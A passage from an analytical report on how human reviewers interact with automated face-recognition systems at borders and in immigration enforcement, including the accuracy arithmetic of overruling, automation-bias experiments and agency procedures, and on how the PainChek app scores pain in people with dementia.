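Participants switched mostly when they were unsure. When the system was right, they switched to its answer on 30% of the judgements they had called a guess, but on only 6.7% of those they had called definite. When the system was wrong, the figures were 33% and 6.7%. These percentages include cases where the participant already agreed with the system. If those cases are excluded, participants switched about half the time when the system was right and about 40% of the time when it was wrong, by a rough calculation from the published counts. They were not much better than chance at knowing when to switch.

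### When review adds accuracy

Human review improves accuracy only if the operator corrects more errors than she introduces. A system that is 95% accurate gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and 50 wrong. An operator who catches 30% of its errors corrects 15 of them. If she also overturns more than 15 of the 950 correct answers, or about 1.6%, the final results are less accurate than the system's own.

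The same count works for any system. Let *a* be the system's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the operator corrects, and *o* the share of its right answers that she overturns. Then

accuracy after review = *a*(1 − *o*) + (1 − *a*)*c*

This is higher than *a* only if

*o* < *c*(1 − *a*) / *a*

| System's accuracy | Highest tolerable share of right answers overturned, if she catches 30% of errors | The same, if she catches every error |
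|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

When an agency replaces a 95% accurate system with a 99% accurate one, a reviewer who improved the results can therefore start to make them worse, even though she works exactly as she did before. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) tested the extreme case in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*. Their system was right on every pair, so overruling it was always a mistake, and no participant reached 100% accuracy.

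In the 2024 follow-up by Carragher and colleagues, participants on average answered correctly on about 1.1 of the system's two errors and wrongly on about 2.6 of the 38 pairs it had right. Since they caught roughly 55% of its errors, they could have overturned up to 2.9% of its right answers without scoring below the system. They overturned 6.8%, and the number of correct answers fell from the system's 38 to about 36.5 out of 40.

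The condition is equivalent to the odds calculation. Dividing *c* by *o* gives the likelihood ratio of an overruling, which must exceed the odds that the system is right. Those odds are 19 to 1 for a 95% accurate system, but the ratio in the 2024 experiment was only about 8. An operator with the same ratio would improve on an 85% accurate system, because the odds that it is right are a little under 6 to 1.

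Review may therefore do more good if the operator sees only the cases where the system is least reliable. Kokje and colleagues suggest passing only uncertain cases to people, since most of their system's errors had scores close to the cut-off. If the system is right on 70% of such cases, an operator who catches 30% of its errors can overturn up to 12.9% of its right answers without lowering overall accuracy. She may find these cases harder than average, so the agency would have to measure her error rates on them rather than on ordinary ones.

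The formula counts every mistake equally, but an institution may have good reason to weight them differently. Suppose a police force regards wrongly stopping an innocent man as five times as harmful as letting a wanted man go. If 5% of its alerts are false and a constable catches 30% of those, she prevents 15 wrongful stops per 1,000 alerts. By the force's own scale, those stops would do as much harm as 75 missed arrests, so her review is worthwhile as long as she rejects fewer than 7.9% of the true alerts. If she rejects between 1.6% and 7.9%, her review makes the van's results less accurate overall, but the force is still right to want it because it reduces the total harm.

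### What might help

An obvious remedy for automation bias is to hide the system's answer until the operator has made her own judgement. Kokje and colleagues cite two studies of other kinds of decision, by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) and by Noti and Chen (2022), as preliminary evidence that people then follow fewer of the system's wrong answers. For face matching, however, Kokje and colleagues report early results in which judging first changed how people relied on the system and how confident they were, but did not significantly change their overall accuracy.

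The experiment on viewing times cannot show whether judging first helps, because every participant did it. It does show that judging first is not enough to stop people adopting the system's errors. Participants had already recorded a right answer on many of the pairs where the system erred, and they gave up a third to nearly half of those answers. However, they couldn't look at the faces again, whereas an officer who disagrees with the gate can. Even if judging first doesn't improve accuracy, it leaves a record of what the operator thought before the system influenced her, which both the odds calculation and the averaging of ratings require.

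Participants who had 10 seconds instead of 2 were nearly 5 points more accurate before they saw the system's answer, but only about 2 points more accurate afterwards. Allowing more than 10 seconds may help little, because studies that Hua and colleagues cite found that people without a time limit usually decide within 5 or 6 seconds. The volunteers in the 2024 follow-up had no time limit and were still less accurate than the system.

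Some evidence supports selecting operators for ability. In the follow-up, people who equalled or beat the system had averaged 85.7% alone, and the rest 79.2%. Mueller and colleagues also found that people who judged better alone made better use of the system's answers, gaining a larger share of the improvement open to them. But Carragher and Hancock found no such relationship in their first experiment. In the follow-up, the fifteen people with perfect scores had been hardly better alone than those who scored exactly 95%. Some of the fifteen may have been lucky, because the test had only 40 pairs and two system errors to catch, and nobody tested them again.

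Selection also has to be based on a test, because people know little about their own ability. In the follow-up, participants' confidence in their face matching did not correlate significantly with their accuracy. Trust is also an uncertain basis for selection. It was associated with larger gains in the follow-up, but Mueller and colleagues found no relationship between general trust in AI and how much people benefited.

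The evidence for training is even weaker. Carragher and colleagues describe face matching ability as "rather resistant to improvement via training". None of these experiments compared people who were trained to work with a system to people who were not. The feedback result from Fysh and Bindemann is a reason for caution, since training that uses only cases the system gets right could teach officers to follow it when it is wrong.

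Telling operators how accurate the system is has not helped either. Kokje and colleagues gave 94 volunteers the same system, which was right on about 93% of pairs, but described it as 95% accurate, 70% accurate or of unknown accuracy. Performance did not differ significantly between the three descriptions. In the 2024 follow-up, participants knew that the system would be right on 95% of pairs, yet on average they expected to score only 81.5% with its help. Many apparently expected to overrule the system and score lower than it as a result.

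The results on similarity scores are mixed. Mueller and colleagues showed one group of Londoners the score, rescaled so that the threshold was 0.5, and another group only "match" or "mismatch". The two groups were equally accurate. The group that saw only labels was more inclined to answer "same", which in a passport queue means missing more impostors. Its confidence also rose as much on borderline pairs as on clear ones, while the confidence of the group that saw scores changed less when the score was close to the threshold. The groups took part in separate experiments, one after the other, so they may have differed in other ways. Because the system made no errors, the comparison does not show whether scores help people catch them.

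Kokje and colleagues did include system errors, and showed 75 volunteers either a label alone or a label with a similarity score, given as a percentage. With the score, accuracy was only 1.1% higher, and people were surer of their judgements. They were no better at rejecting wrong answers, even though the scores for those were mostly near the cut-off, which could have warned them. Carragher and Hancock had also found no benefit from adding a score to a label. Kokje and colleagues suggest that people become more confident in a label when a score appears next to it, but weigh the evidence when they see a score without a label. If so, an agency that wants to use scores should consider leaving out the label, but no experiment has yet compared the two displays using a system that makes errors.

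### Volunteers and trained officers

Nearly all of the yes-or-no experiments used members of the public who signed up online for a small payment and faced no consequences for wrong answers. They may still be a fair stand-in for ordinary officers at comparing faces. In a 2014 study by White and colleagues, passport officers had the same average accuracy as untrained people, with individual scores between 57% and 95%. Wirth and Carbon (2017), by contrast, found that German passport officers did better than novices, but officers with longer service did worse, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that the advantage may come from initial training. Forensic facial examiners, however, reliably outperform the public.

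Much less is known about how officers respond to a system's answer. Passport officers did poorly in the candidate-list study, which is a reason to doubt that daily use fixes the problem, but they were choosing from eight faces rather than accepting or rejecting one answer.

Real queues also contain far fewer impostors than most experiments, in which half of the pairs show different people. When these mismatches made up only 10% of pairs in a study by Papesh and Goldinger (2014), people missed nearly half of them, compared with a quarter when they made up 50%. Kokje and colleagues showed people a system's answers and varied the share of mismatches between 50%, 10% and 5%. They found no significant effect on accuracy, but people were more inclined to answer "same" when mismatches were rare. The 10% and 5% conditions each contained only one mismatch that the system got wrong, so the experiment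 provides little evidence about whether officers would catch a rare impostor whom the system has let through.

Other differences could favour officers. An officer can see the traveller in person, ask questions, and knows what a mistake may lead to. Kokje and colleagues cite preliminary evidence that people follow fewer wrong answers when they have an incentive to be accurate. But Mueller and colleagues doubt that small cash rewards in a laboratory can reproduce the stakes of a border post, and they call for a study with police and border staff.

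An agency could measure *c* and *o* for its own officers, but this is difficult when the system is very accurate. If the system is right 99.9% of the time, 1,000 ordinary cases contain about one error, which is far too few to estimate how often an officer catches errors. The agency would have to plant wrong answers among the system's real ones. If it planted many, the system would seem less reliable than it is, and officers who noticed would probably rely on it less during the test than they do at work.

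## Disputes over identity at borders and in transit

Most people who use an automatic passport gate never speak to an officer. People the gate rejects must see one, who can usually let them in anyway. Immigration officers also scan faces away from passport control, where the person may not have claimed an identity for the software to check.

### Through a passport gate

The gate reads the photograph stored on the passport's chip and uses a digital signature to check that the issuing country put it there and nobody has altered it. A camera takes the traveller's picture, and software compares the two faces. The gate's computer also looks the passport up in lists of stolen documents and wanted people. The gate opens only if all three checks succeed.

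A gate can stay closed even when the traveller's face matches, because the passport chip is broken or the traveller shares a name and date of birth with somebody on a watchlist. An officer who knows only that the gate stayed closed may look for differences between two faces that the software matched, so her screen should show which check failed.

| Stage | What can go wrong | Who can change the outcome |
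|---|---|---|
| Reading the passport | The chip is damaged, or the gate does not accept that type of passport | The traveller, by trying again, or an officer who examines the passport at a desk |
| Taking the picture | Glare, a hat or a turned head spoils the image | The traveller, by following the instructions on the screen |
| Comparing the faces | The software rejects the holder or accepts an impostor | An officer watching the gates, who can send a traveller to the desk |
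| Desk | The officer doubts a genuine traveller or believes an impostor | The desk officer, after questions and further checks, or a senior colleague |
| Longer examination, which US officers call secondary inspection | Officers refuse entry to someone entitled to it | An officer with the power to admit, and later a court or tribunal if the law allows an appeal |

The number of travellers who reach the desk depends partly on the pictures the software compares. Biometric Update's *Biometrics benchmarks and national ID rollouts show where investment matters* reports that even leading developers' accuracy differs markedly between NIST's tests. One test compares visa photographs with pictures taken at the border, and another compares kiosk pictures with them. An agency should therefore look for the test that most closely matches the comparison made at its own gates.

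US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that staffs American ports of entry, wants to photograph some travellers as they walk instead of asking them to stand still. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) describes the plan, which covers members of Global Entry, CBP's scheme for pre-approved travellers. Photographs of moving faces are more likely to be blurred or taken at an angle. Unless the cameras compensate for this, CBP will have to either send more genuine travellers to an officer or lower the match threshold and admit more impostors.

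### The impostor nobody checks

A traveller who is wrongly rejected has every reason to complain, and an officer is there to hear her. But if the system wrongly accepts an impostor, he can walk on to the baggage hall without anyone who could stop him having looked at his face, unless the officer watching the gates happens to notice him.

Spot checks would do little to close this gap. In the earlier example of an airport with ten million travellers and 1,000 impostors, the gates admitted 100 impostors. If officers pulled aside one in every 100 people admitted, they would stop about 99,000 travellers and could expect to meet one impostor, whom they might not recognise. The agency would also learn almost nothing about how often its gates admit the wrong person, which it can measure by sending testers through with other people's passports.

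An impostor sent to an officer may still get in. In the example, the gates sent the other 900 impostors to the desk, along with about 100,000 genuine travellers. Volunteers in one experiment missed nearly half of the mismatched faces when one pair in ten was mismatched, and at the desk fewer than one in 100 would be. If officers judged by the face alone and missed half, 450 impostors would get in through the desk, more than four times as many as through the gates. Officers can also ask questions and inspect documents, so the real figure should be lower. But a desk officer should still have evidence that the gate did not have before overruling a rejection, rather than rely on a second look at the same photograph.

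### What officers may do in Europe, Britain and the United States

In October 2025, Europe's Schengen area began to replace passport stamps with a database called the Entry/Exit System, which now covers most non-EU nationals visiting for a short stay. It holds a facial image of each traveller and four fingerprints for those aged 12 and over, though visa holders' fingerprints are stored in a separate visa database. On later trips, border staff compare the traveller with the stored record.

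The EU regulation behind the system, adopted in 2017, lets an officer search the database with the traveller's fingerprints, alone or together with the face, if that comparison fails or the officer doubts who the traveller is. This can show that a rejected traveller is who she claims to be, or that she has crossed the border before under another name. The fingerprints are largely independent of the face comparison, because ageing, glasses and a chance resemblance don't affect them.

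Under the Schengen Borders Code, the EU's rulebook for its external borders, a border guard must supervise the gates and self-service kiosks. Only an authority empowered by national law can refuse entry to a non-EU national, and it must issue a decision with precise reasons. A gate's failure to open is therefore not a refusal of entry. The traveller can appeal a refusal, but it stays in force during the appeal. EU citizens have stronger protection. Before turning one back for lack of documents, a member state must give her every reasonable opportunity to obtain them, have them brought to her, or prove her right to free movement by other means.

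At British airports, a Border Force officer examines anyone the passport gates reject. The Immigration Act 1971 gives immigration officers the power to examine people who arrive, and lists what proves a right to live in Britain, chiefly a British passport or a certificate of entitlement. A rejected British traveller has normally just presented a British passport, so the officer only has to decide whether it is genuine and belongs to the traveller.

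US airports often search a small database instead of comparing a traveller's face with one passport. For an arriving flight, CBP's Traveler Verification Service collects passengers' photographs from passport, visa and earlier border records, and searches that set for the face at the desk. EPIC (2025), a privacy organisation, and two dozen other groups wrote to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), CBP's parent department, that CBP checks other sources, mainly federal identity documents, when something is wrong with a match. Their letter cites CBP's October 2025 rule on collecting biometric data from foreigners as they enter and leave. The signatories are critics of face recognition, which makes their account of CBP's caution more credible.

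### Boarding a plane by face

CBP's matching service also runs at departure gates, where it can replace an airline employee's check of each face against a passport. A passenger looks into a camera, the service searches the photographs of people booked on that flight, and the employee's screen shows whether it has found a match.

If the screen shows no match for a man the employee believes is entitled to fly, she can't change the result, but she can check his passport and boarding pass by hand and let him board. If she still has doubts, she can call a CBP officer, who has powers to question him that she lacks. Staff need to be able to check documents by hand anyway, because US citizens may decline the face check (Biometric Update, *ICE's expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*). They can treat a citizen the camera fails to recognise the same way as one who declined.

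The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers before they reach the gates, also falls back on federally issued identity documents, according to EPIC. This is less useful when the software has just compared the passenger's face with the photograph on the same document. The officer can check the document for tampering and look for scars or moles, but a second document with a newer photograph would help her more.

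Some systems make a quick manual check harder. Biometric Update's *Prove-it time for face biometrics providers as tech hits cross-sector mainstream* reports that Hong Kong and Singapore now use face recognition to clear travellers at the border while they sit in their cars. A driver who fails the check may have vehicles queued behind him, so the lane needs a place for him to pull over and meet an officer.

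### Mobile Fortify

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), another part of DHS, arrests people inside the United States and deports them. ICE officers and CBP agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project, which records changes in US immigration policy, dates the first public report of the app to June 2025. The technology news site 404 Media had obtained an email instructing deportation staff to use the app on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know".

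According to a DHS privacy analysis, the officer photographs the person, and the app sends the picture to CBP's Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the app compares those images with the government's largest biometric database. Officers may use the app on anyone, regardless of citizenship, and people have no opportunity to decline. DHS keeps the images for 15 years, even if they match nothing.

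According to user manuals described in 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, the app can show the officer a person's name, date of birth, nationality and "alien" number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered the person's deportation.

As in police searches, the size of the database matters. At an airport, the service may search photographs of perhaps 300 people on one flight. If the threshold allows one false match per million comparisons, a search for someone who isn't on that flight would return a false match only about once in 3,300 searches. At the same threshold, searching 200 million images for a single face would return about 200 false matches. DHS may use a stricter threshold for the app or narrow the search in another way. But a good record at airports is weak evidence of how well the service performs in the street, where there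 is no passenger list to limit the search.

Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Homeland Security, said ICE officials had told lawmakers that an apparent match in the app is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. He said they also told lawmakers that an officer may ignore evidence of American citizenship, including a birth certificate, if the app indicates that the person is an alien. He added that the app's developers at CBP had never intended or tested it for such use.

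This is Thompson's account of what officials said, not a published rule. The department said publicly that it would not "confirm or deny law enforcement capabilities or methods", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. CBP did confirm that its agents were using the app. Neither statement covers what an officer should do when somebody produces a passport.

404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* describes a case that is hard to reconcile with the word "definitive". During a 2025 immigration raid in Oregon, officers used the app on a woman they had detained, and it returned two different names. A CBP official testified that both were wrong. Even without knowing who she was, an officer could have seen that at least one name was wrong because the two didn't match.

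One case is not enough to estimate an error rate. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app about 100,000 times. Even one wrong name in every 200 scans would have meant 500 errors. EPIC's letter mentions another case, in which officials wrongly concluded that a US citizen could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". The press reported that case in April 2025, two months before the first report on Mobile Fortify, so it may have involved a different system.

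A correct match can also mislead an officer, because the government record that the app helps match to a person may be out of date. Someone who entered as a foreigner and later became a citizen may still appear as a foreigner in an old file. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes this problem with Elite, a different ICE app, which maps people who have an "immigration nexus". According to testimony in the case, that term could cover people who had immigrated lawfully and later naturalised.

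### Rules, a bill and two lawsuits

A 2023 DHS directive prohibited officers from using face recognition for identification "as the sole basis for law or civil enforcement related actions". Under that rule, a match could prompt further questions but could not justify an arrest by itself. In November 2025, EPIC and its co-signatories cited the directive as the latest known policy and asked DHS whether it still applied. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, WIRED later reported that DHS had removed department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app. An officer who followed Thompson's account of ICE's position would violate the 2023 directive if it were still in force.

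Thompson has introduced a bill that would confine the apps to ports of entry. It would also require DHS to destroy images and fingerprints of US citizens within 12 hours, according to the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' staff summary, *Realigning Mobile Phone Biometrics for American Privacy Protection Act*. The staff add that ICE deployed Mobile Fortify while it was still in beta testing. Limiting the apps to ports would mean officers again had short passenger lists and passports to check, but it wouldn't settle how much weight to give a match that conflicts with a document.

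In January 2026, Illinois and Chicago sued over the wider immigration operation in their region. Their complaint covered Mobile Fortify and described the images it collects as a biometric registry built without warrants, consent or individual suspicion, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP's expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*. ABC7 Chicago's report on the suit, *Video shows immigration agents using facial recognition on minors* (Rivera, Markoff and colleagues, 2026), included footage of Border Patrol agents outside a high school in Aurora scanning teenagers, few of whom would have had a passport with them.

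Federal judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit at the end of November 2026. The operation had largely subsided by the time the plaintiffs sued, and she considered the threat of future misconduct too speculative to give them standing, according to *Judge Axes Illinois' Challenge To Immigration Crackdown* (Bott, 2026). The ruling therefore leaves open whether an officer may accept the app's result over a birth certificate. La Nación's *Pritzker vs. Mullin* reports that the plaintiffs may file an amended complaint until 1 February 2027.

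In February 2026, Judge Mustafa Kasubhai issued a preliminary injunction in Oregon after finding that ICE had probably made unlawful arrests there. Officers had arrested people without a warrant and without properly considering whether they were likely to escape before one could be obtained. In one operation, officers ran a van's number plate, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed the van without confirming who was driving. A face recognition tool came up in the testimony, but the legal fault was in the arrests, and even a perfect match would not have shown whether the driver was likely to flee.

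Other agencies may face the same problem. In November 2025, CBP launched Mobile Identify, an app for local police who help enforce immigration law. After a scan, it displayed an instruction either to contact ICE about detaining the person or to let the person go. An officer who sees an instruction instead of a score or a pair of photographs has little basis for disagreeing. Committee staff say CBP stopped offering the app in December 2025. In June 2026, however, Biometric Update reported on another app, probably a version of Mobile Fortify, that could reach more than 1,000 state and local agencies. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's summary, it was unclear how anyone could challenge a mistaken match.

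### The British procedure for live face recognition

Immigration Enforcement, the part of the UK Home Office that looks for people with no right to be in the country, also uses face recognition away from the passport desk. Its cameras scan everyone who enters a marked zone and compare them with a watchlist. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) restrict current use to UK ports. The watchlist may include people under a deportation order and people wanted by prosecutors or courts for immigration offences. Immigration Enforcement and Border Force planned a February 2026 trial at the Welsh ferry port of Holyhead, according to the Home Office's *Live facial recognition in Immigration Enforcement* (2025).

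When the system produces an alert, a police officer compares the images. If he thinks they match, he passes the case to an immigration officer, who reviews it again. If she agrees, she sends a description to a third officer, who approaches the passenger, establishes his identity, nationality and right to be in the country, and then decides what to do next.

An alert must not automatically lead to an approach. The approaching officer must be satisfied that there is a match, whatever colleagues think, and must consider whether the lighting, the camera or the person's appearance could have caused the alert. If she receives only a verbal description, she can pick out the right passenger but can't compare his face with the watchlist photograph. For the final judgement to be hers, she should have both the watchlist photograph and the camera image on her phone.

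The second review may add little, because the immigration officer sees the same faces and knows that a police officer has already called them a match. The 801 volunteers accepted 8.5% of the easiest false matches. If each officer alone accepted false matches at that rate, less than 1% would pass two independent reviews, but 8.5% would still pass if the immigration officer always agreed with the police officer.

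Requiring two officers to agree also means that more wanted people are missed. If each officer wrongly rejected one true match in ten, independently of the other, the pair would let 19% of correctly flagged people pass. The Home Office has accepted this in return for fewer mistaken approaches, which makes sense when most alerts are likely to be false. The procedure aims to keep false alerts to one in 1,000. If that means one for every 1,000 faces scanned, 10,000 ferry passengers could produce ten false alerts. If two of those passengers were wanted and both were flagged, ten of the twelve alerts would be false.

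Officers should normally make enough further enquiries to be sure of their grounds before they arrest or detain anyone. If a person resists and the officer honestly believes immediate action is necessary, the officer must make those enquiries as soon as reasonably practicable afterwards. Being unable or unwilling to confirm one's identity is not in itself an offence. Officers may not treat a person's decision to avoid the cameras as sufficient grounds for further enquiries.

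If the passenger turns out to be someone else, the officer reports the result to the colleague running the system, who logs it. She should also offer him a leaflet explaining the technology. The first version of the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2025) requires a count of false alerts after every deployment, along with the apparent age, sex and race of the people concerned. Staff must delete personal data from an alert within 24 hours but may keep anonymous demographic data to look for bias.

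Quickly deleting the two images the officers compared protects the passenger's privacy, but it could make a later complaint harder to investigate. A short written record of why each officer accepted the match would help, and it need not include a photograph.

British practice differs from the use of Mobile Fortify partly in the order of events. In Britain, two officers must accept a match before a third approaches the passenger, so a false alert that gets past them leads to a conversation. American officers usually scan someone they have already stopped, so a false match may determine whether they let the person go. British officers also search for a limited number of people chosen in advance, while the American app can return a record for almost anyone. The British details come from the Home Office's written rules, which do not show how often officers reject an alert in practice. The rules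 may also have changed since February, because *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* (McConvey, 2026) reported on them again in October.

### What a traveller can show

The services differ in what they let a traveller use against a face result.

| Service | What can outweigh the face result |
|---|---|
| EU external border | The officer's examination of the passport, and fingerprints in the Entry/Exit System or visa database. EU citizens may also prove their right to free movement by other means. |
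| UK passport gates | An officer's finding that the passport is genuine and belongs to the traveller |
| CBP entry and exit checks | Identity documents issued by the federal government |
| TSA checkpoints | Identity documents issued by the federal government |
| ICE, using Mobile Fortify | Possibly nothing. By Thompson's account, an officer may ignore even a birth certificate. |
| UK Immigration Enforcement | The procedure ranks no documents. The officer establishes identity by any appropriate and lawful means. |

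When an automated gate rejects a traveller, she needs to show that she is the person in her passport. Presenting the passport again adds little unless the officer spots something the software missed, such as a scar above her lip. A driving licence with a recent photograph is better evidence because it links her current appearance to the name in the passport. Fingerprints are better still if the authorities already have hers on file.

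If an app matches someone to a foreigner's record, he needs to show either that he is a different person or that the record is out of date. A valid US passport can do both, since it carries his photograph and is proof of citizenship under federal law. A birth certificate shows that somebody with that name was born in the United States, but it has no photograph to show that he is that person, so ICE would have a reason not to treat it as conclusive.

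A US birth certificate is evidence against a system's match to a foreigner's record, even though a certificate can be borrowed or forged. Suppose one match in 20 is false, and one falsely matched person in ten can produce a certificate, compared with one correctly matched foreigner in 100. The certificate then raises the chance that the match is false from 5% to about 34%. A US passport with the person's own photograph is stronger evidence. If three falsely matched people in ten can produce one, but only one correctly matched foreigner in 10,000 can, a passport raises the chance from 5% to more than 99%. These figures are invented, but on any plausible figures an officer who disregards a passport is ignoring much better evidence than the match.

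People who have never had a passport are in the worst position. If the databases contain no photograph of them, any match is false, and they can't produce the document most likely to correct it. Officers could instead check a driving licence against state records, take fingerprints, or phone a relative who can send a picture of other papers. Each of these checks takes minutes and doesn't rely on the app's face comparison.

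Documents are less useful when the software has recognised the right person but the watchlist is wrong. The UK's data protection regulator has reprimanded the Home Office for lacking an effective process to find and correct inaccurate data in its border watchlist system, according to Biometric Update's *Identity checks reach further*. A traveller stopped because of such an entry could prove who she is and still not get through, since her identity was never in dispute. She needs the entry corrected, or she may be stopped again on her next trip. In the EU, she can ask for the correction of wrong data in the Entry/Exit System, and in the United States she can apply to DHS's redress programme for travellers.

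## Disputes over whether a patient is in pain

A patient cannot prove that she is in pain the way a traveller can prove her identity with a passport or fingerprints. The International Association for the Study of Pain, the leading professional body in the field, defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" associated with actual or potential tissue damage, or resembling the experience of such damage. *Don't tell me, show me*, a study of how people who live with pain reacted to this 2020 definition, lists notes that accompany it, including that pain is always a personal experience, that nobody can infer it from nerve activity alone, and that a person's report of pain "should be respected".

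The association's earlier definition, from 1979, had a more strongly worded note: if people regard an experience as pain and report it the way they would report pain from an injury, "it should be accepted as pain". According to *Does the IASP definition of pain need updating?*, the association wanted to counter a common medical view that patients whose pain had no visible cause were imagining it. The newer word, "respected", leaves a little more room for doubt, because a doctor can respect a report while looking for a cause and wondering whether the patient understood the question.

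According to *Towards harmonizing the concepts and definitions of pain*, critics also objected that the 1979 definition did not fit infants and people with dementia, who can be in pain but unable to describe it. The 2020 notes say that speech is only one way to express pain and that a person who can't communicate may still be in pain.

### The patient's report

A patient's report of pain is much stronger evidence than a traveller's claim to own a passport. Only the patient feels the pain, whereas an impostor makes the same claim as a genuine traveller. A dispute over pain can therefore have three sides: the patient's report, the clinician's judgement and the system's output.

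If a man says his back hurts but a nurse and a pain app both rate him as comfortable, the majority may still be wrong. After ten years of back pain, he may have learned to sit still and chat through it, which would mislead the nurse and the app in the same way.

Sometimes a patient reports no pain but an observer sees signs of it. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues studied 156 residents of seven nursing homes in Maryland (*Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, 2026). Staff had asked 133 of them about pain, and 13% of those residents reported some. The researchers watched all 156 during an activity such as washing or walking, and saw signs of pain in 27%.

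The two figures measure pain at different times. Staff asked about the previous five days, which a resident with severe memory loss may be unable to recall, while the researchers looked for pain during movement. Residents with better cognition were more likely to report pain, which suggests that some of the others had pain they could not remember or put into words. US guidelines call for observation when cognitive impairment is moderate to severe, but staff had used it for only 14 of the 66 residents in that group. Observers can also be wrong, because wrinkles or Parkinson's disease can make a comfortable person look pained.

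### How PainChek produces a score

PainChek is an Australian phone and tablet app that scores pain in people who cannot reliably report it. Nursing home staff in Australia, New Zealand and Britain used it for more than 2.1 million assessments between 2018 and 2023. A carer points the camera at the patient's face for three seconds, and the software checks for nine small muscle movements from a standard catalogue, the Facial Action Coding System. The carer then completes five checklists of other signs. *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (Babicova, Cross and colleagues, 2021) lists all 42 items.

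| Domain | Who scores it | Items | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | Software | 9 | Lowered brow, tightened eyelids, closed eyes |
| Voice | Carer | 9 | Moaning, crying, sighing |
| Movement | Carer | 7 | Restlessness, freezing, guarding part of the body |
| Behaviour | Carer | 7 | Distress, aggression, confusion |
| Activity | Carer | 4 | Resisting care, altered sleep |
| Body | Carer | 6 | Sweating, rapid breathing, a painful medical condition |

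Each item is worth one point if present. The app adds up the points and assigns a pain level: 0–6 is no pain, 7–11 mild, 12–15 moderate and 16–42 severe. Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018), in *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, recommend assessing the patient at rest and immediately after movement, then again about an hour after any treatment. The carer can score the face by hand instead of using the camera.

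Suppose the nurse on the dementia ward uses PainChek just after moving the woman's left leg. He ticks moaning, freezing, guarding, distress and, because she has arthritis, a painful medical condition. The software detects a lowered brow, which brings the total to six, so the app reports no pain even though the nurse recorded five possible signs of it. If the software also detects tightened eyelids, the total is seven and the app reports mild pain.

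The nurse supplied five of those seven points. He could also have moved her from "no pain" to "mild pain" by deciding that her stiffening counted as resisting care. The app's result therefore depends partly on his own judgement. If he disagrees with it, he should look at which items produced the total. The dispute may be about whether the software missed a grimace, or only about whether six points should count as no pain.

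The software's facial analysis can add at most nine points, which is too few to rate a patient's pain above mild, while the carer's checklists alone can produce a severe rating. *Faces of Pain in Dementia* (Atee, Hoti and colleagues, 2022) analysed 22,194 assessments from Australian care. On average, the face contributed 1.16 points and the checklists 3.79, or about three quarters of the total. The software also detected raised cheeks in 21% of the assessments that the app rated as free of pain, and closed eyes in 15%.

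Scores also varied with who did the assessment and where. After adjusting for age, sex and facial movements, Atee and colleagues estimated average scores of 12.5 when dementia consultants did the assessment and 9.9 when nurses did. The averages for individual homes and care programmes ranged from 7.2 to 19.5, with wide margins of error. Some carers may tick items more readily than others, but consultants may also see patients in more pain, and the data did not include the patients' other illnesses.

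Studies that compare the checklists with the score can be circular, because the checklists feed the score. In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed the 2.1 million assessments. The odds of moderate or severe pain were twelve times as high when the carer had ticked "distressed". But the study measured pain by the PainChek score, and that tick adds a point to the score. The researchers warn that this overlap may inflate the result. The result also can't show that a resident's distress comes from pain rather than fear.

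Mistakes in using the app can cause disputes too. In *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia*, Félix, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave 19 trained caregivers in Portugal nine tasks with a fictional patient. More than 95% succeeded at each of eight tasks, but only 42% succeeded at the other, which was to start an assessment by hand, interrupt it and save it for later. Interruptions are common on a ward, so a nurse who doubts a score should first check that somebody finished the assessment.

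### The American and British validation studies

PainChek's makers and other researchers have mostly tested it against scales that an observer fills in. The most common is the Abbey Pain Scale, on which an observer rates six kinds of sign, including facial expression, vocal sounds and body language, from absent to severe.

Mak, Burack and colleagues (2025), in *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool*, compared PainChek with the Abbey scale in 103 American nursing home residents with moderate to severe cognitive impairment. Two raters assessed each resident at the same time, at rest and after movement, one using PainChek and the other the Abbey scale, and neither saw the other's result. PainChek's support page *Supported App Versions Operating Systems and Devices*, which also describes the trial, reports that the raters worked in five homes and were to assess each resident up to ten times. It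 also reports how often PainChek gave the same level when staff repeated an assessment.

| Pain level | Agreement between PainChek and Abbey | 95% confidence interval | PainChek gave the same level again |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 88.7–96.8% | 82% |
| Mild | 69.1% | 62.0–76.1% | 56% |
| Moderate | 75% | 65.4–86.8% | 53% |
| Severe | 83.3% | 66.7–100% | 25% |

The result for mild pain missed the target set before the study, which required the lower end of the interval to exceed 73%. For moderate and severe pain, the target applied only to the central estimate. Both results met it, but neither would have met the stricter test used for mild pain. Agreement was weakest at the boundary that matters most for a resident who may need a first dose of painkiller.

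The repeat assessments matched in only two thirds of cases overall. Some residents' pain may have changed, and a difference of one point can change the level. On the numerical scores, PainChek was more consistent than the Abbey scale (0.73 against 0.59, where 1 is perfect). Even so, when a patient's result goes from mild pain to no pain, the pain itself may not have changed. PainChek's maker says the results for severe pain are uncertain because few residents had it.

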